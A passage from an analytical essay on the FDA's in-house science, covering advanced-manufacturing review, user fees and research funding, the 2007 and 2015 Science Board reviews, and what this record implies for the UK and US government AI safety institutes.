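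Companies' accounts were less positive than the audit. GAO interviewed 10 drug companies and 5 organizations that represent or work with them, and 14 of the 15 cited problems with expertise, capacity or culture at FDA. Seven said reviewers could lack knowledge of advanced manufacturing. Three said such reviewers took longer, partly because they asked questions that didn't apply to the technology. GAO did not choose a representative sample, and companies generally want fewer questions. But those interviewed used the new methods or worked closely with companies that did, and they complained that expertise had not spread far beyond the team.

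FDA officials replied that some of the problems were a matter of perception. They also told GAO that the agency didn't need to train all its staff in these methods, since it had received only about 19 proposals a year. Training only some staff is a reasonable use of time, but it leaves the knowledge with a few people, and the program would suffer badly if several left at once.

### What companies choose to bring

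Both programs depend on material from companies. FDA can model the link between a drug's blood level and its effect only if the company took blood samples from patients in the right trials. A 2012 article in Applied Clinical Trials covered 79 applications from 2002 to 2008 that needed a pharmacometric review. Nine had no blood-level data from the late-stage trials, which best show whether a drug works. FDA's modellers could still use earlier, smaller trials, but with less confidence.

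The Emerging Technology Program has a bigger blind spot, because it attracts companies that think they have something new. ZHP, for example, would have had little reason to bring the program the process change that put NDMA in its valsartan. Early meetings are good for discussing problems the company knows it has, but are much less likely to reveal a problem nobody has thought of.

Makers of brand-name drugs have also shown more interest in the program than makers of generics, which account for 90 percent of American prescriptions. Some generic companies had joined the program, but as of 2023 FDA had not approved any generic made by continuous manufacturing. Generic makers have small profit margins and often make several products on one line, so changing a line could mean seeking approval for every product made on it. FDA's growing knowledge of new methods therefore applies to only a small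 share of the drugs Americans take.

To look further ahead, FDA paid the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to forecast new manufacturing methods and the obstacles to them. It also published discussion papers on small-scale local production in 2022 and on AI in drug manufacturing in 2023, asking industry for comments before it had received many applications. These are inexpensive ways to learn about methods that no company has yet brought to the program, though companies decide how much to reveal in their answers.

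The National Academies thought that FDA's approach still held innovation back. Citeline's *Advanced Manufacturing May Require US FDA To Think Differently About Guidance* reports the Academies' concern that CDER formally evaluates a technology only as part of an application for a particular drug. A company could therefore invest in a method, win approval for one drug, and still not know whether FDA would accept the method for the next. FDA answered that it would continue to approve drugs rather than technologies, but that the program already offered advice without requiring a specific product. In 2022, Congress went further and required a separate scheme under which FDA can designate an advanced manufacturing technology. The holder of the designation doesn't have to be the company that applies to sell the drug.

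Working so closely with companies carries a risk. Team members help a company solve its problems for years and then take part in judging the result, so they may find it hard to reject a process they helped to shape. FDA also has some stake in the success of continuous manufacturing, because it has publicly encouraged the technology and publicized its audit's estimate that faster approval had been worth $171 million to $537 million in early revenue to the companies. The program's score of 8.9 out of 10 for industry satisfaction suggests good service, but companies might rate a lenient program just as highly.

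There is some evidence that the team's support didn't make FDA lenient. In the audit, inspectors found more process-related problems at continuous plants than at batch plants. FDA suggested that inspectors looked more closely because the plants were new to them. Graduation also helps, because later applications go to reviewers who had no part in the early meetings. The danger is smaller for pharmacometrics, since the modellers can rerun an analysis with the company's data and publish the method.

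### Whether either program could do without researchers

Neither program relies entirely on outsiders. Pharmacometrics needs almost no laboratory work by FDA, but its staff do a great deal of research. The schizophrenia policy came from several years of published studies by people who also reviewed applications. They are in effect researcher-reviewers like those at CBER, but they analyze companies' trial data instead of doing laboratory experiments. FDA would find it difficult to buy the same analyses from a university, which would need access to competing companies' confidential files and would often have to give medical reviewers an answer within weeks.

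This suggests that in fields where companies already produce the relevant data, a regulator can save money on laboratories but not much on scientists. The 91 people the division trained may be as valuable as its models. That includes those who left for industry and now design trials with some idea of what FDA will ask.

In manufacturing, the first successes seem to have depended at least as much on hiring as on research. Fisher and colleagues attribute the 2015 approval to the early meetings and to new staff who had worked with continuous processes in the petrochemical industry. An agency that needs expertise quickly can sometimes recruit it from another industry. FDA could do so here because the basic engineering was old and only its use in drugs was new, but it could not have hired people with 20 years' experience of gene editing.

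Research became more useful as the program grew. FDA staff used it to write guidance, train inspectors and check companies' models. FDA paid universities and companies for some of it, so a mostly external research program might have produced similar results, if FDA had staff who could use them. CDER says it tracks how many approvals and other decisions its manufacturing research has influenced, but it sets no target because it can't control what companies submit. Publishing those numbers, with a short account of what each project changed, would be more informative than counting conference talks.

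The conditions for graduation suggest where researchers matter most. In 2021, FDA transferred continuous direct compression to ordinary reviewers, but only for production lines that measure the powder mixture directly with light. Applications in which the company uses a model to predict whether the powder is evenly mixed still go to the team, whose members can consult colleagues who have built such models.

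## User fees and the money for research

User fees pay for many of FDA's early meetings with companies but for much less of its laboratory research. Research lost its share of the drug fees in the 1997 renewal and has since depended mostly on appropriations, which have grown much more slowly than the fees.

### How the fees work

Companies agreed to pay fees only on three conditions, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026). The fees had to be reasonable, FDA had to spend all the revenue on improving review, and the agency had to commit to long-term reform with specific targets. Congress passed the act in 1992 and has renewed it every five years since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, FDA may spend the fees only on work necessary to review drug applications, and the fees must add to what the agency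 already spent on that work.

FDA works out the targets with industry and other groups, and the health secretary sends them to Congress in a letter. For fiscal 2002, for example, FDA agreed to finish reviewing 90 percent of standard new drug applications within 10 months.

The law also sets minimums, known as triggers, to stop Congress from using the fees to replace taxpayers' money. FDA's *FY 1998 PDUFA Financial Report* gives the conditions FDA had to meet each year before it could collect and spend fees:

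1. FDA's total appropriation, without fees, had to be at least as large as in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation.
2. Congress had to specify the amount of the fees in an appropriations act.
3. FDA had to spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it had in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation.

The fees gave companies the faster drug reviews they wanted. GAO found in 2002 that the fees had let FDA increase its drug review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Fees supplied 7 percent of the money for drug review in fiscal 1993 and nearly half in 2001. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts the current share at roughly 70 percent.

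### How the minimums squeeze other work

The minimum FDA must spend on drug review can reduce the money for other work even when the agency's budget keeps up with inflation. Suppose Congress gives FDA $200 million, and the agency spends half of it on drug review. The next year, prices rise 3 percent and Congress raises the budget 3 percent, but it reserves all the new money for a food safety program. FDA must still spend 3 percent more on drug review. It also adds a margin of 5 percent, because it won't know exactly how much it has spent until the year is over.

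| Appropriated money ($ million) | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Drug review, legal minimum | 100 | 103 |
| Drug review, safety margin | 0 | 5 |
| New food safety program | 0 | 6 |
| Everything else | 100 | 92 |
| Total | 200 | 206 |

After inflation, the $92 million buys about 11 percent less than the $100 million did. FDA can't use user fees to make up the difference because it may spend them only on review.

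Much the same thing happened in the 1990s. FDA officials told GAO that Congress had reserved almost all of the agency's funding increases for particular programs, such as tobacco and food safety. From fiscal 1994 to 2001, FDA also had to find about $250 million for pay raises that its appropriations didn't cover. And it regularly spent more on drug review than the law required, because falling short would have cost it the fees and forced it to lay off reviewers. GAO's figures, with the last year from FDA, show by how much:

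| Fiscal year | Minimum for drug review ($ million) | Appropriated money spent ($ million) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 124.3 | 152.3 | 23% |
| 1997 | 125.9 | 148.0 | 18% |
| 1998 | 148.0 | 151.8 | 3% |
| 2001 | 158.2 | 162.7 | 3% |
| 2002 | 163.4 | 185.8 | 14% |

When Congress renewed the fees in 1997, it based the new minimum on what FDA had actually spent. Because FDA had spent far more than the old minimum that year, the new one was $22 million higher. FDA could no longer return that money to other work without losing the fees. In the 2002 renewal, Congress let FDA fall up to 3 percent short of the minimum without a penalty, which reduced the need for a safety margin.

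Between fiscal 1992 and 2000, staff for everything other than drug and biologic review fell by 15 percent, from 7,736 full-time positions to 6,571. According to GAO, the activities that suffered included factory inspections and generic drug review. GAO did not count laboratory staff separately, so its audit is better evidence of general staffing cuts than of any particular effect on research.

### What happened to research

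The drug fee program did not cover the device center, the food center or NCTR, so the minimum on appropriated spending for drug review did not protect their laboratories' funding. FDA counted some laboratory work at CBER and CDER as part of drug review, including lot release, the development of tests, and research on products that were approved or under review. Appropriated money for that work could count toward the minimum. But the minimum applied only to total spending on drug review, so a center could move a scientist from laboratory work to reviewing applications and still satisfy the law.

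From fiscal 1993 to 1997, CBER paid for this research with both fees and appropriations. Finn reported that roughly $10 million a year came from fees, which would have been about 12 percent of the fees FDA spent in 1997. FDA was to phase out this use of fees by fiscal 2002. CDER's spending on drug review rose by 13 percent in fiscal 1998, while CBER's stayed at about $66 million despite substantial pay increases. FDA attributed the difference to the phase-out and planned to reassign researchers to fill much of CBER's need for more review staff. It also warned that its knowledge of fields such as gene and cell therapy would depend increasingly on appropriations.

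CBER's median approval time for biologics rose from 12 months in 1997 to about 22 in 2001, although this change should have shortened reviews if research had been slowing them. CBER approved few products each year, and some companies submitted weak applications, so the increase doesn't show that losing researchers caused delays. But it does suggest that moving scientists from research to review work doesn't reliably shorten reviews.

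The 1997 agreement also set targets for meetings with companies. FDA reviewers estimated that a meeting involving every review discipline took 125 to 545 hours of staff time, including preparation. In fiscal 2001 the agency scheduled 1,361 meetings, though many were presumably smaller. At a center like CBER, these meetings take up time for some of the people who run laboratories.

By fiscal 2006, the human drugs program had only a very small research program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration* (2008), and NCTR had a third of FDA's research budget. Frank Young, a former commissioner, exaggerated when he told a House committee in 2007 that a reorganization had "eviscerated" CBER's research, since years later CBER still had hundreds of research staff. David Kessler, another former commissioner, complained more moderately that money for research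 on important regulatory questions was increasingly scarce.

David Korn, who chaired the 1997 subcommittee, thought part of the problem was that nobody had explicitly asked Congress to support research, which FDA had always buried in its larger budget. He hoped that industry, as FDA's customer, would make the case to Congress, although companies had just argued against spending their own money on research.

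The fees may not be the main reason research suffered. Appropriations for biologics had been rising before 1993, then fell and leveled off when the fees began. Congress may have let fees replace taxpayers' money, but it was also trying to reduce the deficit at the time. Without the fees, FDA would have had fewer reviewers and even more reason to take scientists out of laboratories.

### When fees do pay for science

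Later agreements let FDA spend fees on more than reviewing applications. The 2002 renewal provided about $71 million over five years for monitoring the safety of new drugs after approval, which could reveal side effects that the trials had missed but wasn't laboratory research. The current drug agreement continues the meetings on model-informed drug development. Generic drug makers, who began paying fees under a 2012 law, fund a regulatory science program that includes research on how to show that complicated generics match the original product.

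Companies will pay for regulatory science when they expect it to help them win approval. Congress has to appropriate money for most other work, such as NCTR's megamouse experiment or the search for contaminants.

### The 2007 fight over field laboratories

The FDA's field laboratories, which test products in factories, in shops and at the border, have been vulnerable too. In 2007 the agency planned to close several of them, including the only one that tested for radiological contaminants. Pink Sheet's *Dingell Says Lab Closures “Frightening,” FDA District Chief Expects Problems* reported that leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee called the plan a threat to national security. An FDA district chief expected the reorganization to hinder the agency's work at first.

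A laboratory that tests for radiation costs money every year and may seem unnecessary until there is a nuclear accident. The members of Congress who objected to the closures could argue their case easily because voters understand emergencies, but explaining why a reviewer should spend half the week growing cells is harder.

### Budgets since 2021

User fees supplied almost a quarter of FDA's budget in 2008, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Limited Resources Undermine FDA*. They now supply more than half. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's June 2026 fact sheet, whose text gives inconsistent percentages for the same changes.

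| $ million | 2021 | 2026 | Change | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All FDA, budget authority | 3,285 | 3,427 | +4% | 3,308 |
| All FDA, user fees | 2,766 | 3,641 | +32% | 3,850 |
| Human drugs, budget authority | 689 | 685 | −1% | 632 |
| Human drugs, user fees | 1,308 | 1,813 | +39% | 1,905 |
| Biologics, budget authority | 254 | 259 | +2% | 207 |
| Biologics, user fees | 183 | 342 | +87% | 367 |

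Prices rose much faster than 4 percent over those five years, so FDA's appropriations bought less in 2026 than in 2021. About $72 million of the proposed decrease for 2027 comes from moving NCTR out of FDA, but the biologics cut is unrelated to that move.

The change has been especially large in biologics, where fees provided 30 percent of the budget in 2006. BioPharm International's *Limited Resources Challenge Regulators* gives figures for 2008 that work out to 34 percent. The share was 57 percent in 2026 and would reach 64 percent under the 2027 request. The biologics budget can therefore grow even while a source of money for CBER's laboratories shrinks.

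The request would cut biologics appropriations by 20 percent, yet FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027* budget document shows the number of positions those appropriations fund rising slightly, from 774 to 781. FDA would therefore have to cut something other than staff numbers. It describes its agency-wide savings as a reduction in bureaucracy, but I doubt that cutting administration alone could save this much at CBER. Equipment, supplies and research contracts would be obvious targets.

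The same document sets aside $41.6 million to ensure that programs spend enough appropriated money to keep their fees. More than 30 years after the first fee law, FDA still has to protect spending on review before it can decide how to use the rest of the money. Some research would still gain from a $57 million package, mostly aimed at food safety, that includes work on AI and on alternatives to animal testing.

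### Layoffs, vacancies and the reorganization

By ITIF's count, FDA lost about 3,500 jobs in 2025, nearly 20 percent of its workforce. BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* relayed a warning that the layoffs could cause FDA to miss its spending minimums and lead to a "catastrophic collapse" of the fee program. The program hasn't collapsed. FDA kept collecting fees and, as Al-Faruque reported, published its fiscal 2027 rates in July 2026.

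FDA's budget tables show full-time positions in the drugs program falling from 8,057 in fiscal 2025 to 6,929 in 2026. Devices fell from 2,680 to 2,323 and biologics from 1,730 to 1,549. In all three programs, positions paid for by fees fell by a larger percentage than those paid for by appropriations, so fee funding didn't protect staff as one might have expected from the 1990s. But these figures are a poor guide to the effect on laboratories, because a researcher-reviewer may do both work that qualifies for fees and work that doesn't on the same day.

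FDA has called back some of the device staff it had fired and has begun to recruit replacements. In the summer of 2026, NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes* reported that the agency was hiring about 2,200 people. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies that November, and a lawyer interviewed for the article didn't expect the shortage to end soon.

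The October 2026 reorganization will probably affect laboratories mainly through the new central office for hiring and finance. The office could save money if it is well staffed. If it isn't, laboratories may wait months to hire a chemist or get approval to spend money they already have, much as NCTR's scientists struggled to get supplies in 2025.

FDA is also giving up or moving some laboratory space. Its 2027 request includes $13.5 million for changes in rent, partly to cover double rent while it decommissions laboratories.

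### What Congress has to decide

The 2027 spending bills are unfinished, and stopgap funding has postponed the proposed biologics cut. The fee programs for prescription drugs, generics, biosimilars and devices all expire by the end of September 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FDA’s Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026). The new Congress, where Democrats control both houses, will have to consider renewing them in its first year.

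Congress has never let the drug fees lapse for long, because FDA would lose much of its review staff. It faces no such deadline for research. It could use the fee renewal to set a minimum for in-house research spending, like the one for review, but the experience of the 1990s is a reason for some caution. FDA might overspend to be sure of meeting the minimum, and a later renewal might lock in the higher amount. The money would then come from inspections or other work without its own minimum. A separate appropriation for research at each center would be simpler and would let Congress see what it was cutting.

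## The 2007 finding that FDA science was at risk, and the plans around it

FDA has often argued for research money by describing what it can't do without the funding. In March 2004, when Mark McClellan was commissioner, it published *Innovation or Stagnation?*, the paper that began its Critical Path Initiative. In November 2007 a group of mostly outside experts went further and concluded that FDA's science was too weak for the agency to do its job. Congress and FDA created new offices, partnerships and plans, but in 2015 another group found many of the same problems.

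### The Critical Path Initiative

The critical path is the route from a promising discovery to an approved product. FDA complained that scientists had become much better at discovering possible treatments, while the methods for testing them had changed little. A company might use genetics to choose a target for a new drug and then depend on decades-old animal tests to predict whether the drug was poisonous. FDA wanted better biomarkers, computer models and trial designs.

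The initiative eventually listed 76 areas that needed work. The experts who examined CDER for the FDA Science Board in 2007 saw some early results. FDA had joined companies and others in consortia to test biomarkers and predict toxicity, and other countries had copied some of its successes. But the experts thought the initiative had largely stalled. For example, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had found that CDER's drug reviewers and safety specialists worked together badly, but FDA could afford only two pilot projects in which safety staff took part in reviews.

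CDER was clearly short of money. It had about $15 million for all of its research, roughly what the Institute of Medicine thought a single program in a new field might need. Divided equally among the 76 areas that FDA called high priorities, that would have been less than $200,000 each. FDA hadn't ranked the areas, so even a much larger budget might have achieved little in most of them. The CDER group also doubted that the ordinary reviewers who judge applications were much involved. If they weren't, senior managers could have developed better tools that reviewers didn't use.

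### Who judged FDA in 2007

In December 2006 the commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, asked the Science Board whether FDA's science and technology could support the agency's work over the next decade. The board formed a subcommittee of three of its members and 30 outside advisers. Gail Cassell, a vice president of the drug company Eli Lilly, chaired it. The others included a Nobel laureate, a senior NIH official and Peter Barton Hutt, a food and drug lawyer who had been FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s.

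FDA staff were to gather the basic facts first. The subcommittee then divided into nine groups. Six covered one center each, and the other three covered genomics, information technology, and safety monitoring and statistics. The members interviewed FDA staff and some outsiders, and read earlier reviews and agency documents. They did not visit laboratories or evaluate particular research programs. Von Eschenbach had not asked them about money, but they decided they couldn't explain the gaps in FDA's science without discussing it.

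### Science, staff and computers

The FDA Science Board subcommittee had three main findings. The first was that FDA's scientific base had eroded and its scientific organization was weak. The subcommittee named eight fields in which FDA was struggling to keep up, including nanotechnology, robotics and treatments made from living cells. Nobody at FDA was responsible for spotting such fields and deciding which ones the agency needed to learn about. The two centers responsible for food and animal products were in the worst condition. FDA's inspections of food establishments fell from 34,919 in 1973 to 7,783 in 2006.

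The second finding was that FDA had too few scientists and did too little to train and keep them. In some important fields, they left at twice the rate of scientists at other government agencies. The subcommittee also counted the people who worked in laboratories:

| Center | Laboratory staff | Fellows | Visiting scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDER | 54 | 19 | 11 |
| CBER | 343 | 77 | 0 |
| CDRH | 205 | 14 | 10 |
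| Center for Veterinary Medicine | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for CBER and CDRH may include technicians, so CDER may not have been as far behind as it looks. The subcommittee exaggerated when it wrote that some individual professors' laboratories had more money and staff than major FDA centers. CDER had about 2,360 employees and a budget of $432 million, so the comparison is plausible only for its laboratories.

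The third finding, on information technology, had the most concrete evidence. As many as 80 percent of FDA's network servers were more than five years old. Its email failed while the agency was investigating contaminated spinach. Inspectors still wrote their reports by hand, and the import system couldn't distinguish road salt from table salt. FDA kept valuable data from clinical trials on paper in warehouses, without copies. It spent about $16,000 per employee on information technology, compared with about $35,000 at the CDC.

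The subcommittee said that fee-funded review of drugs and devices might be an exception to FDA's general weakness. It also thought CBER managed research well, because the center set priorities rigorously, invited outside reviewers and had its laboratory scientists take part in reviews and inspections.

The possible exception for fee-funded review is some evidence that laboratories are not essential to it. CDER reviewed most new drugs, yet only about 3 percent of its scientific staff worked in laboratories. If its reviews were in better shape than the rest of FDA's work, funding for reviewers was probably a bigger reason than bench research. But the group that examined CDER found "glaring and troubling deficiencies" in its scientific capabilities, so the subcommittee's members may have disagreed about how good the reviews were.

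### New laws and new employees

In its best-known comparison, the subcommittee reported that Congress had passed 123 laws affecting FDA over 20 years, while the number of employees paid for by appropriations had risen by only 646, or 9 percent. Hutt, in an appendix to the same FDA Science Board report, put the increase at 817, or 12 percent. The two figures start from different totals for 1988. Hutt conceded that FDA had no validated historical data on its budget, staff and workload.

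Comparing only the first and last years also leaves out what happened between them. The first two rows of this table come from Hutt. The third shows the budget FDA would have needed each year to maintain the purchasing power of its 1988 budget if its costs rose by 5.8 percent a year, the rate Hutt used.

| | 1988 | 1994 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees paid for by appropriations | 7,039 | 9,167 | 7,856 |
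| Appropriations ($ million) | 478 | 876 | 1,574 |
| Needed to keep up with 1988 ($ million) | 478 | 670 | 1,394 |

The subcommittee said that FDA had lost more than $300 million to inflation over the whole period. At Hutt's rate, however, FDA's appropriations had grown faster than its costs since 1988. They had fallen about $250 million behind since 1994, when FDA was at its largest. FDA had a serious problem, but it began later than the subcommittee's figures suggest.

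Counting laws is also a crude way to measure work, since one law may require a form and another a new program. Hutt's examples are more persuasive. In 1994 Congress authorized FDA to set manufacturing rules for dietary supplements, and the agency took until 2007 to finish them. In 2005 Congress told FDA to write rules for transporting food safely, and by late 2007 it had not begun. These delays are good evidence that FDA needed more people, including scientists, to write rules, but much weaker evidence that it needed more laboratories.

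### What the subcommittee wanted

The FDA Science Board subcommittee accepted that FDA could never hire all the experts it needed. It proposed the Incubator for Innovation in Regulatory and Information Science, a small unit of at least 20 scientists who would watch new fields and connect FDA with university research centers. The unit would mostly manage projects and leave the research to others. The subcommittee also wanted a chief scientist, regular outside reviews of every center, and a reserve of outside scientists for emergencies, which it compared to the National Guard.

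The report's advice on keeping research from drifting away from regulatory needs was inconsistent. It praised CBER for involving laboratory scientists in daily regulation, but said that scientists developing new methods for the food and veterinary centers should be isolated from regulatory crises. Both approaches have merit. Constant emergencies had made long-term work at the food centers nearly impossible, but scientists who never deal with emergencies may not learn which methods the agency lacks.

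### How good was the evidence?

At least ten of the 33 members held or had held senior jobs at drug or food companies. These jobs gave them useful experience of dealing with FDA as applicants, but also gave some of them a stake in what FDA did next. The group that examined CDER, chaired by an executive of the biotechnology company Genentech, suggested that CDER consider approving important new drugs provisionally while it monitored their safety. The group also classed generic drug approvals as a lower scientific priority. Both positions would suit companies that develop new drugs, though the first might also benefit patients.

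The group's example of provisional approval was abacavir, an HIV drug that reached patients through an accelerated process. Some patients had dangerous allergic reactions, and GlaxoSmithKline, which sold the drug, and a university group separately found a genetic marker that predicted them. The science was very good, but one of the subcommittee's three Science Board members, Allen Roses, had just retired as GlaxoSmithKline's senior vice president for pharmacogenetics. The case is also an odd choice for a report on the importance of FDA's own science, because the company and the university solved the safety problem without an FDA laboratory.

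The subcommittee's reliance on interviews is a bigger weakness. Staff almost unanimously said that FDA had too few scientists. They were in a good position to know, but most people in most organizations think their department needs more staff, and the subcommittee had little independent evidence to check them against. The group reviewing CDER admitted that nobody could judge the staff's expertise from the job titles and head counts it received. It still reached a harsh conclusion, citing complaints from companies and the fact that only three of 18 review divisions had journal clubs, where staff meet to discuss new papers.

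The report does not measure whether weak science led to bad decisions. The subcommittee wrote that poorly trained scientists tend to decide slowly, wrongly or not at all, which sounds reasonable, but it cited no sample of decisions. It could have checked, for drugs that FDA later withdrew or applications that it delayed for a long time, whether a better-informed reviewer would have acted differently. Without such evidence, its statement that American lives were at risk is more convincing for food inspection, where FDA was plainly doing less, than for the review of new drugs.

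Its examples of successful research have a similar problem. One was FDA's work on test methods for pulse oximeters, which didn't lead the agency to catch the devices' errors in Black patients.

The first reactions to contaminated heparin began in the same month that the subcommittee finished its report, and FDA had to recruit outside scientists in a hurry, including two with conflicts of interest. The subcommittee's emergency reserve was meant to avoid this, since FDA would have checked the reserve's members for such conflicts.

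### What Congress and FDA did

Soon after the report came out, Congress restored some of the money it had earlier cut from FDA. The agency also got a chief scientist and a foundation to support its research, the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The FDA Science Board subcommittee of 2015 wrote that Congress had created the foundation in response to the 2007 report. But the 2007 report describes the foundation as recently established and cites a new law requiring a chief scientist, so Congress had acted on both before the report was finished. The subcommittee that wrote the 2007 report may have influenced Congress while preparing it, but it wasn't solely responsible for these changes.

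Like the 1997 subcommittee, the 2007 subcommittee wanted strong central control of FDA's science, including its budget. By 2015 the Office of the Chief Scientist had the much weaker role of coordinating and promoting science. Program directors could agree on priorities through a Senior Science Council. The 2015 subcommittee did not include the proposed incubator among the changes it considered most important.

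The Reagan-Udall Foundation is a nonprofit corporation outside the government. It can bring companies, universities and patient groups together, and it can raise money that FDA can't. The 2007 law allowed it at most $1.25 million in federal funds, a small sum for modernizing product development. The 2015 subcommittee liked the idea that the foundation could run projects whose results FDA would later regulate, without creating a conflict of interest for the agency. That may be too optimistic, because if a company helps pay for a new test and then submits a product that relies on it, FDA still needs its own staff to decide whether the test is any good.

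FDA set up its first Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation at universities in 2011. The one at the University of Maryland held 16 workshops in two years and ran focus groups with patients and doctors. In 2012 FDA also began inviting outsiders to propose research contracts. One contract funded a partnership with the University of Auckland to build free software that models the bones and muscles of the lower body, for use in designing hip and knee implants. A reviewer could use such a model, or at least ask a company why its own model produced a different result. The benefit of a workshop is harder to trace. The 2015 subcommittee suggested that the foundation might help assess how useful the university centers were, so it evidently thought this was not yet known.

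Also in 2011, FDA published a strategic plan for regulatory science with eight priorities, ranging from toxicology and manufacturing to behavioral science. It added a ninth, on the safety of the global supply chain, in 2013. Nine priorities are easier to manage than 76, but these were broad enough to include most of what FDA's scientists were already doing. The 2015 subcommittee credited FDA's programs and partnerships with enabling the agency to meet the first eight, which included modernizing toxicology. But it also said that much of FDA's toxicology still rested on decades-old principles.

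### The verdict in 2015

The commissioner asked for the new review in 2013. Cassell and Barbara McNeil, a Harvard professor, had served on the 2007 subcommittee and now helped judge how FDA had responded to it. The 12 members relied heavily on documents and presentations from FDA. They called the response "extensive, transformative, and laudable," citing the new offices, higher funding, a system for monitoring product safety through health insurance claims, and a central campus with modern laboratories. They also noted that FDA was approving new drugs sooner than other countries' regulators.

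Their list of remaining problems is long, and much of it would have fit in the 2007 report:

| Problem in 2007 | Situation in 2015 |
|---|---|
| FDA struggled to recruit and keep good scientists. | Pay was still too low and hiring too slow. |
| Staff had little time or money to keep up with their fields. | New training programs existed, but federal rules severely limited attendance at conferences. |
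| FDA chose outside partners mainly for convenience. | It had many more partners, but needed to match them to its priorities. |
| Congress passed new laws without paying for them. | It had provided only a fraction of the money needed to carry out a major food safety law. |

The FDA Science Board subcommittee gave the example of a doctor who was willing to take a 50 percent pay cut for public service, but to whom FDA might be able to offer only a quarter of their current salary. The law allowed higher pay for scientific experts, but the Department of Health and Human Services restricted FDA's use of it. FDA also had the resources to inspect about 1,000 of some 133,000 foreign food producers a year.

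The members ended by repeating the 2007 warning that FDA's mission was at risk. FDA could still have improved a great deal while its duties grew even faster, and reviewing a new drug is a different job from inspecting food producers abroad. But "transformative" is a strong word for changes that had left pay, hiring and training much as they were. The subcommittee wasn't asked to look closely at FDA's computers, so one of the three main findings of 2007 got little follow-up.

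One study that it cited came closer to the kind of evidence missing in 2007. FDA scientists had examined 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. FDA approved about half of them on the first attempt, and the scientists traced many of the delays and rejections to avoidable mistakes by companies, such as choosing the wrong dose or a poor measure of whether the drug worked. Someone could study FDA's mistakes in the same way.

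### Why the reviews repeat themselves

The 2007 subcommittee complained that FDA seldom followed the recommendations of the committees that reviewed it, and thought lack of money was the main reason. Money is at least part of the reason, because these committees report to the commissioner, who can create an office or publish a plan but can't appropriate money or rewrite federal pay rules. Commissioners therefore create offices and publish plans, and the next committee finds that FDA is still short of staff.

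The committees also ask for too much at once. The 2015 report has 43 numbered recommendations, many of them in several parts. It says that nothing matters more than recruiting and keeping scientists, but otherwise gives little guidance on what FDA should do first if it can carry out only five recommendations. With a list that long, an agency can truthfully report progress every year without making the most difficult changes.

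The reviews are also less independent of one another than they seem. The committees were largely made up of scientists and other experts in the field, who mostly asked FDA's staff and managers what was wrong, and later members read the earlier reports before they began. The 2007 subcommittee was impressed that half a century of reports had reached the same conclusions. The reports may all have been right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests.

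New science also keeps creating gaps in FDA's knowledge. In 2007 the worries included genomics and wireless medical devices, and by 2015 they included 3D printing and the microbiome, the community of microbes that live in the body. Because FDA regulates every kind of medical product, it will always have such gaps, and a committee that looks for them will find them. FDA would learn more from a committee that tried to work out which gaps had caused a wrong or late decision.

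That would require better records than FDA has usually kept. Hutt called the lack of historical data on its budget, staff and workload "appalling," and noted that an advisory committee had found the same problem in 1991.

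## What the FDA record implies for government AI safety institutes

The FDA has had more than a century to learn how a regulator can use its own laboratories. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, have existed only since 2023. The British and American institutes do a good deal of research, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

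### The two institutes in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

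AISI's scientists study how much models can help with cyberattacks, how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse, and how people could control a model that doesn't behave as intended. They publish their findings and give away Inspect, a program for testing models. A researcher gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers, so another laboratory can run the same test on a different model.

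However, AISI can't require companies to submit their models for testing before release; they do so voluntarily. In September 2026, this arrangement partly broke down. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had declined to submit its latest one. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) then cited reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

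In October the British government announced that its early access to AI models would continue. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was confident about testing the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the federal government has since adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

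CAISSI is much smaller than AISI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026. One builds infrastructure for large, quick evaluations, but NIST mentions no computing resources on the British scale. IFP, a think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million and considered that too little for its duties. NCTR's funding is about five times as large.

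CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for research and pre-release testing. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* adds that these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated. The center has also evaluated Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its other work includes a report on monitoring AI systems in use and, according to NIST, an arrangement to test AI that federal agencies are considering buying.

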